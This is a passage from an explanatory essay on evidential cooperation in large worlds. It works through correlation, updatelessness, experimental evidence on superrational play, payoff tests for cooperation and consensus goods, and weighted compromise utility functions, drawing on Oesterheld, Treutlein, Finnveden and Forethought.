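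He could try to bind himself today, perhaps by spending his time among people with other values until he comes to share them. But that might be hard to undo if he later found a mistake in the argument for ECL. Choosing to do this is also a much more specific decision than "commit to the common good", so fewer distant agents would face anything like it. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure could make a commitment hold more easily. The reply is therefore more convincing for some future AI systems than for the humans now considering ECL.

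### Whether there is a correct answer

Oesterheld says that talk of correlated decisions makes sense only if one treats probabilities as degrees of belief. On this view, the correlation between two distant agents depends on what the person estimating it knows, so it isn't a quantity that someone could in principle look up. Suppose two identical programs face the same choice a thousand times and cooperate every time. Because their choices don't vary, a statistician would find no correlation in the record. The correlation exists for someone who doesn't yet know what the programs do and would learn about one from seeing the other.

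It is hard to test beliefs about how your own choice correlates with someone else's. Suppose Alice believes that Bob will probably cooperate if she does and probably defect if she doesn't. Once she has cooperated, she may find out whether the first belief was accurate, but she can't find out what Bob would have done if she had defected. If they are in regions with no causal contact, she can't check either belief. Two intelligent agents could therefore agree about every testable fact and still disagree about how much their choices reveal about each other. If Alice thinks the connection is strong and Bob thinks it is weak, he has no reason to cooperate, and they may never get evidence that either of them is wrong.

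FDT doesn't avoid the difficulty, because an agent using it must ask what would be different if its procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that this question has no well-defined answer, and so FDT is ill-defined. If a program returns "help", supposing that it returns "don't help" contradicts mathematics, so it's unclear what else would be true. EDT needs only the agent's conditional beliefs, so this criticism doesn't apply to it directly. But an agent using EDT still has to form those beliefs, and Oesterheld thinks the right answer probably depends on the agent's prior assumptions.

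We constantly test how well one person's decision predicts another's when neither person is us. A method that predicts accurately for thousands of such pairs deserves some trust when we are one of the pair. Capable agents also have to predict many other things, and if a few general methods are much better for this than the rest, agents in distant places will probably find the same ones. Their estimates of how strongly their decisions are correlated might then be close enough for them to cooperate. Nobody knows whether such a common set of methods exists, so anyone estimating these correlations should allow for the possibility that distant agents, reasoning well, have arrived at much lower figures.

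### Total and usable influence

Even strong evidential influence may be of little use. Oesterheld gives a calculation in which 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us. If the remaining agents number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. But suppose 9.9 million of these share our values. They would have served those values anyway, so only the other 100,000 can provide the help we were hoping for.

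Nguyen and Aldred write that there are reasons to think an agent can use only a small fraction of its total influence. Their examples and Oesterheld's show how a large part of it might be wasted.

The agents we influence most may have little to offer us. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that we may have a lot of influence over close copies of ourselves in other quantum branches. But those copies already want much the same things as we do and are no more powerful. Superintelligences with alien aims might be able to do far more for us, but our decisions may provide hardly any evidence about theirs.

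An agent can use its influence only through policies that others would have matching reasons to adopt. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who notices that everyone in the donation game reasons alike and tries to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If all twenty players followed it, he would get $43. But the other players don't care about Dennis, and the reasoning that leads him to his policy would lead a player called Dana to "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". By exempting himself, Dennis gains evidence that all the others are exempting themselves too.

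Influence can also run in one direction. In an example from the FAQ, Alice's choice is evidence for her about Bob's, Bob's is evidence for him about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence for Charlie about Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred think Alice should help Charlie, who influences her, rather than Bob, whom she influences. If all three help whoever influences them, Bob helps Alice. If they all help whoever they influence, Bob helps Charlie, so Alice's influence over Bob benefits Charlie instead of her. To cooperate well, she therefore needs to know who influences her, which is even harder to estimate than her own influence over others.

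Oesterheld leaves open how far cooperators would divide into groups based on how strongly they correlate with one another, and notes that this matters most if agents with the same values are especially strongly correlated. Nguyen and Aldred also consider that agents might fall into several clusters, each with its own way of making decisions, and have influence only within their cluster. This wouldn't be a problem if each cluster contained a wide range of values, since its members could cooperate with one another and ignore everyone else. But if clusters formed around values, agents would have no influence on anyone with different values, so there would be nobody worth cooperating with.

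### How knowledge weakens the evidence

Your choice can tell you something about other agents only while you are uncertain what they will do. Oesterheld illustrates this with a story about a devious postal worker. You have decided to cooperate in the donation game, and you take a postcard marked C to the post office. The staff there have been reading players' cards for years and can now predict the answers almost perfectly. The worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, then hands back your card so you can change your answer.

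If you trust the prediction far more than anything you could infer from your own choice, you should expect about one other cooperator whether you cooperate or defect. You will get $2 if you cooperate and $7 if you defect, so even an evidentialist should change the card. The same would be true if the worker had said that all the others were cooperating, because you would get $38 by cooperating and $43 by defecting.

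Afterwards you realise that the worker told everyone much the same thing. Each player heard that most of the others would defect and so defected too, which made the prediction right. Any one player would be glad to have the information, but when all of them have it, nearly everyone gets between $5 and $7 instead of $38.

Our ignorance of distant civilisations therefore helps ECL, but only while it lasts. We know almost nothing about what they choose, but some of them may know a lot about civilisations like ours. Nguyen and Aldred raise the possibility of superintelligences that already know everything about us and our actions. Helping us would give them no further reason to expect our help. Finnveden also argues that knowledge destroys this kind of influence. If the most powerful agents are also the best informed, they may have the least reason to cooperate with us.

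One response is updatelessness. If you had considered the matter before going to the post office, you would have wanted to commit to sending in C whatever the worker said, because this would be evidence that similar players were making the same commitment. If they all make it, an accurate worker has to predict that everyone will cooperate, and everyone gets $38. An updateless agent sends in C even if it never made the commitment. It still responds to information in ordinary cases. If it bites into an apple that tastes foul, it throws the apple away, as it would have planned to do beforehand.

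Counterfactual mugging shows what this can cost. Omega, the trustworthy predictor from the earlier story about copies, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If the coin then lands tails, an updateless agent pays the $100 even though it gets nothing in return.

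Oesterheld accepts this and recommends updatelessness to anyone interested in ECL. His main argument is that an agent that takes non-causal considerations seriously would choose to become updateless about everything it might learn later. This argument doesn't clearly extend to what the agent has already learned. Oesterheld mentions other arguments that would cover past information, but he describes them as more complicated and less well established.

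DiGiovanni rejects the usual argument altogether. He cares about what happens in the actual world, and once the coin has landed tails, the world in which it landed heads is not actual. He compares this to a case in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if the driver predicts that you will pay once you reach a cash machine in town. You would like to be someone who pays, but once you reach the machine, you are better off keeping the money. DiGiovanni thinks your incentives have changed, and he finds no independent reason for your later self to honour what your earlier self would have wanted. On this view, if a distant superintelligence has already worked out what we do, it has no reason to act as if it hadn't.

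Nguyen and Aldred suggest that evidentialists who aren't updateless may do better to commit to ECL early, because their influence may shrink as they learn more. They add that anyone working on ECL may have to consider when to stop learning about other civilisations. People today know so little about other civilisations that the concern is mostly about how much their partners know.

### Whether cooperating could make others defect

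A correlation could also be negative. If the man's decision to help made it less likely that the art lover would relieve misery in her world, he would give something up and lose her help as well.

Oesterheld finds it implausible that, for most agents, their choices are negatively correlated with yours. Suppose you think that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL decide to cooperate, and you then learn that a randomly chosen agent from this group cooperates. You would raise your estimate slightly. To lower it, you would need to believe that agents tend to do the opposite of one another. A few agents may reason exactly as you do and then reverse the conclusion, but there is no obvious reason why evolution would produce many of them.

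Oesterheld thinks an agent can't gain by making itself negatively correlated with the others so that it could defect and thereby expect them all to cooperate. If its choices weren't correlated with theirs to begin with, it could already defect, and the modification would add nothing. If they were positively correlated, its decision to modify itself would be evidence that the others were doing the same, so it should expect more defection. It also can't adopt a rule of doing the opposite of everyone else and then defect regardless. That wouldn't ensure that the others cooperate, just as resolving to write down the hundredth digit of π and then writing 6 wouldn't ensure that the digit is 6.

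He adds a mathematical limit. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Carl, then Ann and Carl always do the same, so three agents can't all be perfect opposites. To generalise this, count cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. The covariance of two agents' choices measures how far they vary together, and lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Now consider the total number of cooperators among *n* agents. Its variance is the sum of the *n* individual variances, each at most 1/4, and the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Since a variance can't be negative, those covariances can't add up to less than −*n*/4, so

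average covariance ≥ −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

The average covariance between pairs of agents' choices can be as high as 1/4, however many agents there are. With a million agents, it lies between −0.00000025 and 0.25. If each agent is as likely to cooperate as to defect, then for the average agent, cooperating instead of defecting can lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, but could raise it by as many as 999,999. Oesterheld suggests that if we are uncertain which way the correlations go, we should act as though positive ones dominate, because our choice hardly matters otherwise. He says that the details of this argument, and even whether it works, depend on how our uncertainty is distributed.

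The limit applies to the average over all pairs, so it is less reassuring for ECL than it first appears. Suppose the million agents are divided into two equal camps with different values, and that everyone within a camp chooses alike while the two camps always choose differently. The average covariance is then exactly −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which the limit permits. An agent who cooperated would learn that everyone in its own camp was making a sacrifice and nobody in the other camp was. This is an extreme form of what DiGiovanni and Buhler worry about. It is unlikely, though, given Oesterheld's earlier point that there is no apparent reason for the art lover to reach the opposite conclusion from the same argument. A correlation near zero between the two camps is much more plausible.

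### What people do in experiments

Humans are the only reasoners whose choices we can study directly. In Hofstadter's trial, 14 of the 20 players defected, which rules out a near-perfect correlation between players' choices but is little evidence for or against weaker ones. Measuring a weaker correlation would require repeating the trial with many groups and checking whether the number of cooperators varied more from group to group than it would if everyone chose independently.

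The players' explanations, some of which Oesterheld quotes, are more informative. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, and calculated that he would then get about three times as much by defecting. He had used himself as evidence about the others, as ECL requires, but he treated their choices as fixed when he decided to defect, even though his own assumption implied that they would make that decision the same way.

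Some laboratory results fit superrationality better. Oesterheld quotes Pothos and colleagues' summary of a prisoner's dilemma study by Shafir and Tversky, in which the same participants chose under different conditions.

| What participants knew | Share who defected |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 97% |
| The other player had cooperated | 84% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 63% |

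If people who weren't told the other player's choice had simply guessed it and responded as they did when told, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated. Instead, 37% did, more than twice as many as when they knew the other player had cooperated. Neither kindness nor a wish to return favours explains this, since both should have had the most effect when people knew the other player had cooperated. An evidentialist would expect this pattern, which is a laboratory version of the postal worker's effect.

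The usual explanation is that people were being irrational, perhaps because they don't think through each possibility when they are uncertain. But the percentages alone are also consistent with tentative superrational reasoning. Oesterheld also mentions a study by Fischer, in which people were more likely to cooperate if they thought the other player would probably choose as they did. Superrationality predicts this, but people who have already decided to cooperate may also like to think that others are equally decent. Other research suggests that concern for reputation plays a part. Kanazawa and Fontaine found that cooperation varied with subtle cues that someone might be watching, such as a video image of another participant.

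Oesterheld tentatively concludes that most people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. If so, the decisions of those who take superrationality seriously are not strongly correlated with the average person's, and their best partners may be a small and unusual group, on Earth and elsewhere.

None of these experiments compared players who shared values with players who didn't. Everyone in Hofstadter's game wanted money, each for a different bank account, and all the players were human. A more useful test would pair some people who want a prize to go to the same charity and others who favour different charities, then measure how well one person's choice predicts their partner's in each kind of pair. Similar accuracy in both would count against DiGiovanni's view, at least for humans. It would be much weaker evidence about two species that have never met, because they could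 differ far more than two people who disagree about charities.

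## Calculating whether cooperation pays

Nobody knows how much more your choice reveals about agents who share your values than about agents who don't. But we can calculate how large that difference could be before cooperation stops being worthwhile. The answer depends on whether the agents all want the same thing, want different things, or want different things but share a minor interest.

Below, c_s is your influence over each agent who shares your values and c_d is your influence over each agent who doesn't. An influence of 0.01 means an agent is one percentage point more likely to choose an option if you choose it. Unless stated otherwise, the values add up across regions.

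### When everyone wants the same thing

Suppose a woman wants there to be as little suffering as possible, wherever it occurs. She can fund a project that prevents 10 hours of suffering or one that prevents 8. A million other agents face the same choice and want what she wants, and she has an influence of 0.01 over each. If she picks the better project, she should expect 10,000 more of them to pick it than if she picked the other. The gap between her options is then 2 hours from her own act plus 20,000 hours from theirs. Counting the other agents makes the stakes about ten thousand times higher but doesn't change which project she should pick.

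The same is true with more than two options. Influence over *N* like-minded agents multiplies every difference between the options by 1 + c_s × *N*, so it can't change how the options rank. Nguyen and Aldred conclude in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that if all the agents you influence have exactly your values, you should act as if they didn't exist.

This applies only to comparisons between ways of serving the shared value. The woman might also be deciding whether to give $100 to the better project or spend it on a concert. If she cares about her own evening out but not about strangers' evenings, her influence multiplies the value of the donation but not the value of the concert. Like-minded agents can therefore give her a reason to donate more, but not to choose a different project.

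### When the agents want different things

Oesterheld works through a simple case in which *n* agents make perfectly correlated decisions. Each wants something different and doesn't care whether the others get what they want. An agent can produce b_u units of value for itself, or b_other units for each of *k* agents picked at random. Oesterheld assumes for now that we can compare units between agents.

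If you serve yourself, so does everyone else, and you get b_u. If you help others, everyone helps others, and each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of picking you. You can then expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × b_other units, which is just *k* × b_other. You should therefore help when

*k* × b_other > b_u.

The number of agents cancels out because a larger group has more helpers but also more agents to be helped. Your own values get no special priority under this rule. If you can help only one stranger, you should help her whenever you can benefit her even slightly more than yourself. The number of agents who refuse to cooperate also doesn't matter, since they would refuse whatever you did.

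This leaves out agents who share your values, the critics' main concern. The following extension of the model includes them, but it is only an illustration and Oesterheld does not propose it. Suppose *h* agents hold your value and *m* other values have *h* holders each. Every agent can add b_u units to its own value, or b_other units to each of *k* other values picked at random.

If you help others, you give up b_u yourself. Each of the other *h* − 1 agents who share your value is also more likely to give up b_u, by c_s. Meanwhile, each of the *m* × *h* agents with other values is more likely to help, by c_d, and has a *k*/*m* chance of picking your value. Multiplying these together, *m* cancels out, and you should help when

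c_d × *h* × *k* × b_other > b_u + c_s × (*h* − 1) × b_u.

If *h* is very large, your own sacrifice is negligible next to those of the agents who share your value. You can then divide both sides by *h*, which leaves

c_d × *k* × b_other > c_s × b_u.

If the two influences are equal, this is Oesterheld's rule. If c_d is one hundredth of c_s and each agent can help only one other value, the help must be more than 100 times as efficient as serving oneself. In the story of the art lover and the man who cares only about suffering, the help was exactly 100 times as efficient, so the man would only break even.

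The earlier calculation for these two looked more favourable because it ignored like-minded agents. Suppose that his helping also makes each agent who shares his values 90 percentage points more likely to give up 1 unit. For every art lover, the expected gain is still 5 units and the expected loss is 0.9, so he should still help. If his influence over art lovers were half a percentage point instead of five, the expected gain would be 0.5 units, less than the loss, and he should refuse.

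The assumption that all values are equally common puts every agent in the same situation, provided that the values are also neutral towards one another, as Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil note in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, a draft of the later explainer. Without this symmetry, cooperation might benefit you but not the agents whose help you need.

### Whether a larger universe helps

Nguyen and Aldred show the effect of a large population with an example in which there are a million agents, 1% of whom share your values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of value spread evenly over everyone's values. The first row of the table uses their figures, and the other rows change the influence or the population.

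| Agents | Influence over those who share your values | Influence over the rest | Expected gain if you keep $1 | Expected gain if you share $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 100 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |

In the third row, your influence is so weak that the dollar you give up makes sharing not worthwhile. With a hundred times as many agents, that dollar hardly affects the result, and sharing is worthwhile again. This is why Nguyen and Aldred say that the absolute level of influence stops mattering once the population is large enough.

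However large the universe is, sharing is worthwhile only if the ratio between the two influences is above roughly one third, because sharing produces three times as much value. If your influence over strangers in the first row were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, you could expect only about $15.50 from sharing and should keep the dollar.

A large total population isn't quite enough either, because your own sacrifice becomes negligible only if many agents share your values. Suppose yours are unique, so that *h* is 1. The test is then c_d × *k* × b_other > b_u. If your influence over strangers is 0.001 and each stranger helps one other value, their help would have to be more than 1,000 times as efficient. Adding strangers with more values wouldn't change this, since each stranger would be less likely to pick yours. Johannes Treutlein leaves a similar question open in *Modeling evidential cooperation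 in large worlds*, noting that if there are as many kinds of agent as there are agents, the situation may resemble one with only a few players.

### Two checks on the test

In Treutlein's model, which is more general than the illustration, agents belong to types with different values and options, and each is uncertain about the others' types. To check whether a joint plan benefits your type, you add up what agents of every other type would do for you under the plan, weighting each type by how likely a random agent is to belong to it. You then subtract what agents of your own type would give up, weighted the same way. If there are very many agents, you can ignore your own act.

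To allow for imperfect similarity, Treutlein multiplies each weight by the probability that an agent of that type makes decisions as you do. Suppose this probability is c_s for your own type and c_d for each other type, and there are *M* equally common values. The other types together contribute c_d × *k* × b_other / *M*, and your own type gives up c_s × b_u / *M*. *M* cancels, so the result is the same test.

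Treutlein also shows that a plan can be self-supporting if it leaves every type at least as well off as when all serve only themselves. This means that the agents can have beliefs about one another under which, according to EDT, each does best by following the plan. But all agents serving only themselves can also be self-supporting. Passing the test therefore shows that there is something to gain from cooperating, but not that similar reasoners will cooperate.

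A second check comes from Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, who allows values to overlap. Let *f* be the average overlap between your values and those of a random civilisation, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth *f* times as much to you as an equal benefit to your own values. With ECL, it is worth

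*f* + (1 − *f*) × c_d/c_s.

If there is no overlap, only c_d/c_s is left, which agrees with the test above when *k* is 1. Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 0.18 and the ratio about one third, while admitting to being "pretty clueless" about the ratio. On these figures, ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by about two and a half, from 0.18 to 0.45. If the ratio were one hundredth, the value would rise only to about 0.19. ECL therefore makes less difference to someone who already cares about what most civilisations want than to someone who doesn't, and almost none if influence over strangers is weak.

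### Giving a little instead of switching completely

These tests cover only all-or-nothing help, but an agent can usually divide its resources. If returns diminish, the first few units spent on a stranger's values may do a lot of good even though the last few would do very little. Treutlein studies two equally common types of agent, each of which can spend resources on either type's values. With square-root returns, doing twice as much good takes four times the resources. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of good.

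The table applies Treutlein's formulas to different ratios of influence. It shows how much each agent should spend on the other type and how much both types gain compared with serving only themselves. The logarithmic figures assume that each agent has a billion units of resources.

| c_d/c_s | Square-root returns: share given | Gain | Logarithmic returns: share given | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
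| 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |
| 1/99 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, the gains almost vanish as influence over strangers weakens. Stuart Armstrong, who studied acausal trade, called this a "double decrease" because agents give less to one another and each also discounts what it expects to receive. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink much more slowly, because even a small gift to neglected values benefits them greatly.

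Some cooperation is worthwhile in every row, so a low ratio doesn't always rule out ECL. But at a ratio of 1/99 with square-root returns, the man should spend only 0.01% of his resources on art lovers, and his values would gain 0.005%. The effort of working out what art lovers want could outweigh that gain.

### A good that everyone values a little

In the cases so far, helping a stranger has done nothing for the helper's own values. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an article by the research organisation Forethought, considers agents whose values partly overlap. Each has a private good, which only the agent who makes it and that agent's copies value. There is also a consensus good, which all the agents value at least a little.

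In the article's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with a consensus good, something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the consensus good, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If a galaxy of the consensus good is worth 1 unit, each person gets 1,000 units when everyone makes simulations and a million units, a thousand times as much, when everyone makes the consensus good.

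Ordinary self-interest prevents this. Whatever the others do, you lose 1,000 units and gain 1 by switching your own galaxy to the consensus good. You would like everybody else to switch while you keep your simulations, and everybody else is in the same position. Governments can solve this free-rider problem with taxes, but Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can. It models a contract that takes effect if 90% of 100 million people agree to pay $1 each. If people value the consensus good 0.001% as much as their private goods, a successful contract would give each of them benefits worth $900. Yet in the model the contract takes effect only about once in 100,000 times, because people hope that enough others will sign without them.

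ECL could change the calculation without any contract. Spending a dollar on your private good is evidence that correlated agents spend theirs on their own private goods, which are worthless to you unless those agents are your copies. If you spend it on the consensus good instead, that is evidence that they do too, and you benefit from each of their dollars whatever their private values are.

Suppose that for each agent who shares your private values there are *D* agents who don't, and that a dollar's worth of the private good is worth *V* times as much to you as a dollar's worth of the consensus good. Everyone who switches a dollar adds to the consensus good, but only agents with your private values take anything away from your private good. If many agents share those values, switching is worthwhile when

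1 + *D* × c_d/c_s > *V*.

The left side is the number of dollars that go to the consensus good for every dollar your private good loses. Suppose *V* is 1,000, as in Forethought's example, and *D* is a million, which is purely an assumption.

| c_d/c_s | Consensus dollars gained per private dollar lost | Compared with the 1,000 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,001 | about a thousand times as many |
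| 0.01 | 10,001 | about ten times as many |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | barely enough |
| 0.0001 | 101 | about a tenth as many |

Forethought's main formula simply counts correlated agents, as in the first row, though the article adds that one should weight each agent by its degree of correlation. Its authors disagree about how closely private values correlate with ways of making decisions, and so about the size of the multiplier.

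A ratio of 0.01 was a serious obstacle for the man and the art lover, but here it leaves a tenfold advantage. Making a consensus good is like helping with *k* equal to a million, because the same act benefits agents with a million different private values. If such goods exist, they are the most promising use of ECL in these calculations. They don't exist if values diverge completely, and if values converge completely, everyone will pursue the same aims anyway.

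As before, the size of the universe cancels out if agents with your private values become more numerous along with everyone else. It doesn't cancel out if the private good is more self-centred. The woman with $100, for example, may want to attend the concert herself and care nothing for concerts attended by her copies. Her private loss is then one dollar for each dollar she gives, however large the universe is. If she has an influence of 0.01 over each of a billion agents, she should expect each dollar to be matched by about ten million dollars for the consensus good. Forethought mentions that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰.

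### Free-riding and dictators

Forethought claims that ECL removes the incentive to free-ride. An agent can't expect everyone else to fund the consensus good while she buys her private good, because if she does, everyone correlated with her will buy their own private goods too. The player who tried to exempt anyone named Dennis from cooperating had the same problem.

The claim is right for perfectly correlated agents, but it weakens as the correlation falls. Suppose half of all strangers would fund the consensus good anyway, and your funding it makes each of them only slightly more likely to fund it too. You can then expect nearly all of their contributions whatever you do. So in the last row of the table, you should keep your money and benefit from what they fund, even under EDT. A causal decision theorist would do this in every row. Forethought acknowledges that funding depends on the agents'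 decision theories and on how strongly correlated they think they are.

The article also argues that ECL could work under a dictator. In one of its models, the world has $100 trillion to spend. If ten billion people have equal shares and coordinate perfectly, they spend $99 trillion on the consensus good. A dictator spends $400 on basic needs, the rest on the private good, and nothing on the consensus good, because nobody else on Earth can share the cost. Under ECL, the dictator has partners, because correlated agents live beyond causal reach however power is distributed on Earth.

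This shows that a dictator could have the same kind of reason as anyone else, though perhaps not an equally strong one. A dictator's decision may be correlated mainly with those of other dictators, and the multiplier depends on how many there are and what they want. Concentrated power also makes the outcome depend on one person's view of decision theory. Among ten billion people, some would probably accept ECL and spend on the consensus good, while a dictator who accepts CDT would spend nothing on it.

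### What happens when returns diminish

With constant returns, an agent spends everything on whichever good is worth more per dollar, so a small change in the multiplier can switch its whole budget. Forethought's model shows how diminishing returns make this shift more gradual. Each of the ten billion people has $10,000. The value of basic needs rises with the square root of spending, while each dollar spent on the private good is worth 0.025 units. Without coordination, people spend $400 on basic needs, the point beyond which another dollar would add less than 0.025 units, and the other $9,600 on private goods.

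With coordination, each dollar someone gives brings ten billion dollars to the consensus good, which is worth 0.05 units to that person. People then spend nothing on private goods and fund the consensus good instead, which also has constant returns. Their spending on basic needs falls by three quarters, to $100.

If ECL provides a multiplier a hundred times larger, the same arithmetic implies that a person would spend one cent on basic needs and give away the other $9,999.99. Nobody would willingly live like that, so a square-root function probably describes people's preferences poorly when the multiplier is enormous. The result also shows how much the argument relies on the consensus good having constant returns at any quantity.

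Agents should give less to the consensus good if its returns diminish. Suppose a million perfectly correlated agents have one unit of resources each. Each values its private good at 1,000 per unit and the consensus good at the square root of the total amount in the universe, and only these agents produce the consensus good. If they all give everything to it, each gets 1,000 units of value, the same as without cooperating. They do best by giving a quarter of their resources, which leaves each with 750 units of value from the private good and 500 from the consensus good. With constant returns, they would have done best by giving everything.

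Forethought gives a reason to expect nearly constant returns. If the universe already contains far more good than you can affect, your contribution is too small to change how much the next unit is worth. This is persuasive if you count only what your own act causes. But under ECL you consider what a vast number of agents do, and together they might change a large share of the total. The same difficulty arose for average utilitarians, who can treat distant lives as a fixed background only if correlated choices don't affect too many of them.

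Diminishing returns don't reverse Forethought's conclusion about coordination. In every set of preferences the article examines, making coordination possible increases spending on consensus goods or leaves it unchanged. The size of the increase varies widely.

### People with fixed budgets for giving

Some people may not respond to the multiplier at all. Forethought observes that learning how effective some charities are rarely leads people to give a much larger share of their income. They behave as though they had set aside separate budgets for themselves and everyone else.

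Suppose someone gives away 5% of her income *because* she values the combination

*x*⁰·⁹⁵ × *g*⁰·⁰⁵,

where *x* is what she spends on herself and *g* is what she gives. If ECL multiplies the effect of her giving by a million, *g* becomes 1,000,000 × *g*. The whole expression is then about twice as large for every possible division of her income, so the best division is still 95% and 5%. The same is true of any other multiplier.

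According to Forethought, such preferences could come from a bargain between two parts of a person, one interested only in private goods and the other only in consensus goods. The parts bargain only over how much of the person's own money each controls, so the terms don't depend on how much of the consensus good exists in the universe or how much strangers contribute to it.

This fits Finnveden's expectation that ECL won't make people much less selfish. ECL could still affect how she spends the 5%. If that money is for universe-wide aims, she can use the earlier tests to decide whether to spend it on her own version of those aims or on something more agents value.

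### When a narrower good wins

An agent funding a shared good may not choose the one with the widest appeal. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of ten billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists for the same country. He values a unit of resources at 1 if it is spent on his private good, 0.01 if it benefits his country and 0.0001 if it goes to the consensus good. If all the nationalists each give a unit to their country, he values the total at 10 million. If all ten billion people each give a unit to the consensus good, he values the total at only 1 million. He should therefore cooperate with the other nationalists.

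In general, the narrower good is worth more when the size of the smaller group, multiplied by how much you value its good, exceeds the same product for the larger group. For ECL, you should also weight the members by correlation, which can favour the smaller group further. If the nationalist had only a tenth as much influence over the other nine billion people as over his fellow nationalists, the consensus good would be worth 190,000 to him, and his country's good would be worth more than fifty times as much.

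Agents beyond causal reach can't do anything for his country. But they could produce some other goods with narrower appeal where they are, such as societies of human-like minds or a particular kind of art. Forethought hopes that acausal cooperation will favour goods with very wide appeal, because it could include many more kinds of mind than cooperation on Earth. That seems likely if correlations are about equally strong across all these minds. If correlations are much stronger between similar minds, ECL may instead lead to many separate groups, each producing what its own members like.

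Such groups can harm agents they leave out. Treutlein gives an example with three players who get 5, 5 and 15 units when each pursues only its own aims. The first two can get 8 each by instead serving a goal they share, but the third then gets only 5, because it had been benefiting from what they did for themselves.

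## Setting the terms between unequal agents

In most of the calculations so far, the agents had the same options, so each only had to make the choice it hoped the others would make. Real civilisations would differ in what they own, what they know and what they can do for one another, and they can't negotiate. They might all want to cooperate but not know how much each should give, or to whom.

### Dividing the cakes

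Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who own cake. They reason alike, and they know what each of them likes and owns. Each can send any amount of cake to the others, but they can't talk, and they must send their cake before they receive any. In the table, a cake of the flavour a player likes less counts as 1 unit for that player. Player 3 likes both flavours equally, so every cake counts as 1 for Player 3.

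| | Owns | Tastes | Value of own cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Likes vanilla twice as much | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | Likes strawberry four times as much | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | Likes both equally | 1 |

Causal decision theorists would keep everything they own, but all three players could do better by exchanging cake. Oesterheld suggests the division in the first row below. The divisions in the other rows also improve on keeping everything.

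| Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets | Value to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 5, 4, 2 |
| 2½ vanilla | 1½ strawberry | ½ strawberry, 1½ vanilla | 5, 6, 2 |
| 2 vanilla | 2 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 4, 8, 2 |
| 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 6, 4, 2 |

The second row is better than the first for player 2 and just as good for everyone else. Player 2 would choose the third row, and player 1 would choose the fourth. Because the players can cut the cakes anywhere, infinitely many other divisions would also leave all three better off.

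In the donation game, sending in C is evidence that similar players send in C. Sending player 2 half a strawberry cake gives player 1 much less clear evidence about what player 2 will do. Player 2 has no strawberry cake to send back, and nothing in the situation determines how much vanilla would be a matching gift, so the players may reason identically and still not know what to expect from one another.

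### One standard for everyone

Oesterheld's solution is for every agent to adopt the same compromise utility function, the weighted sum of everyone's utility functions described earlier, and do whatever scores highest by it. All the agents face the choice of whether to adopt this function, however different their resources are, so they can match each other in that choice without taking the same actions.

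A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 justifies using a weighted sum. Suppose that the agents and the compromise all rank gambles by expected utility, and that whenever every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. The compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions, with no need for negative weights. Harsanyi's proof contained an error, but others have since proved the theorem.

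If two gambles give every agent the same expected utility, the compromise has to rank them equally, so it can depend only on the agents' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each agent's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities from the two. The value the compromise assigns to the coin toss has to be the same kind of average, and a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities meets this requirement.

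Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover agents who give one value absolute priority over another. It also doesn't specify the weights. You could give your own values a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0, which would satisfy the theorem's assumptions without being a compromise.

Oesterheld argues against giving your own values even slightly more weight than those of others. Suppose each of two agents can give up 2 units of its own values to provide 3 units of the other's. If each counts its own values double, it weighs a loss of 4 against a gain of 3 and declines. If both had accepted, each would have gained 1 unit. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always forgo gains like this, and had no general proof.

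*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a reason, in a wide range of cases, for agents to maximise the same weighted sum of values. Treutlein assumes that values add up across regions and that each agent can adjust its actions smoothly, always doing slightly more for one value and slightly less for another. If two agents then maximise different weighted sums, some other plan would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Agents with only a few options might use slightly different weights without missing any such improvement.

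### Choosing the weights

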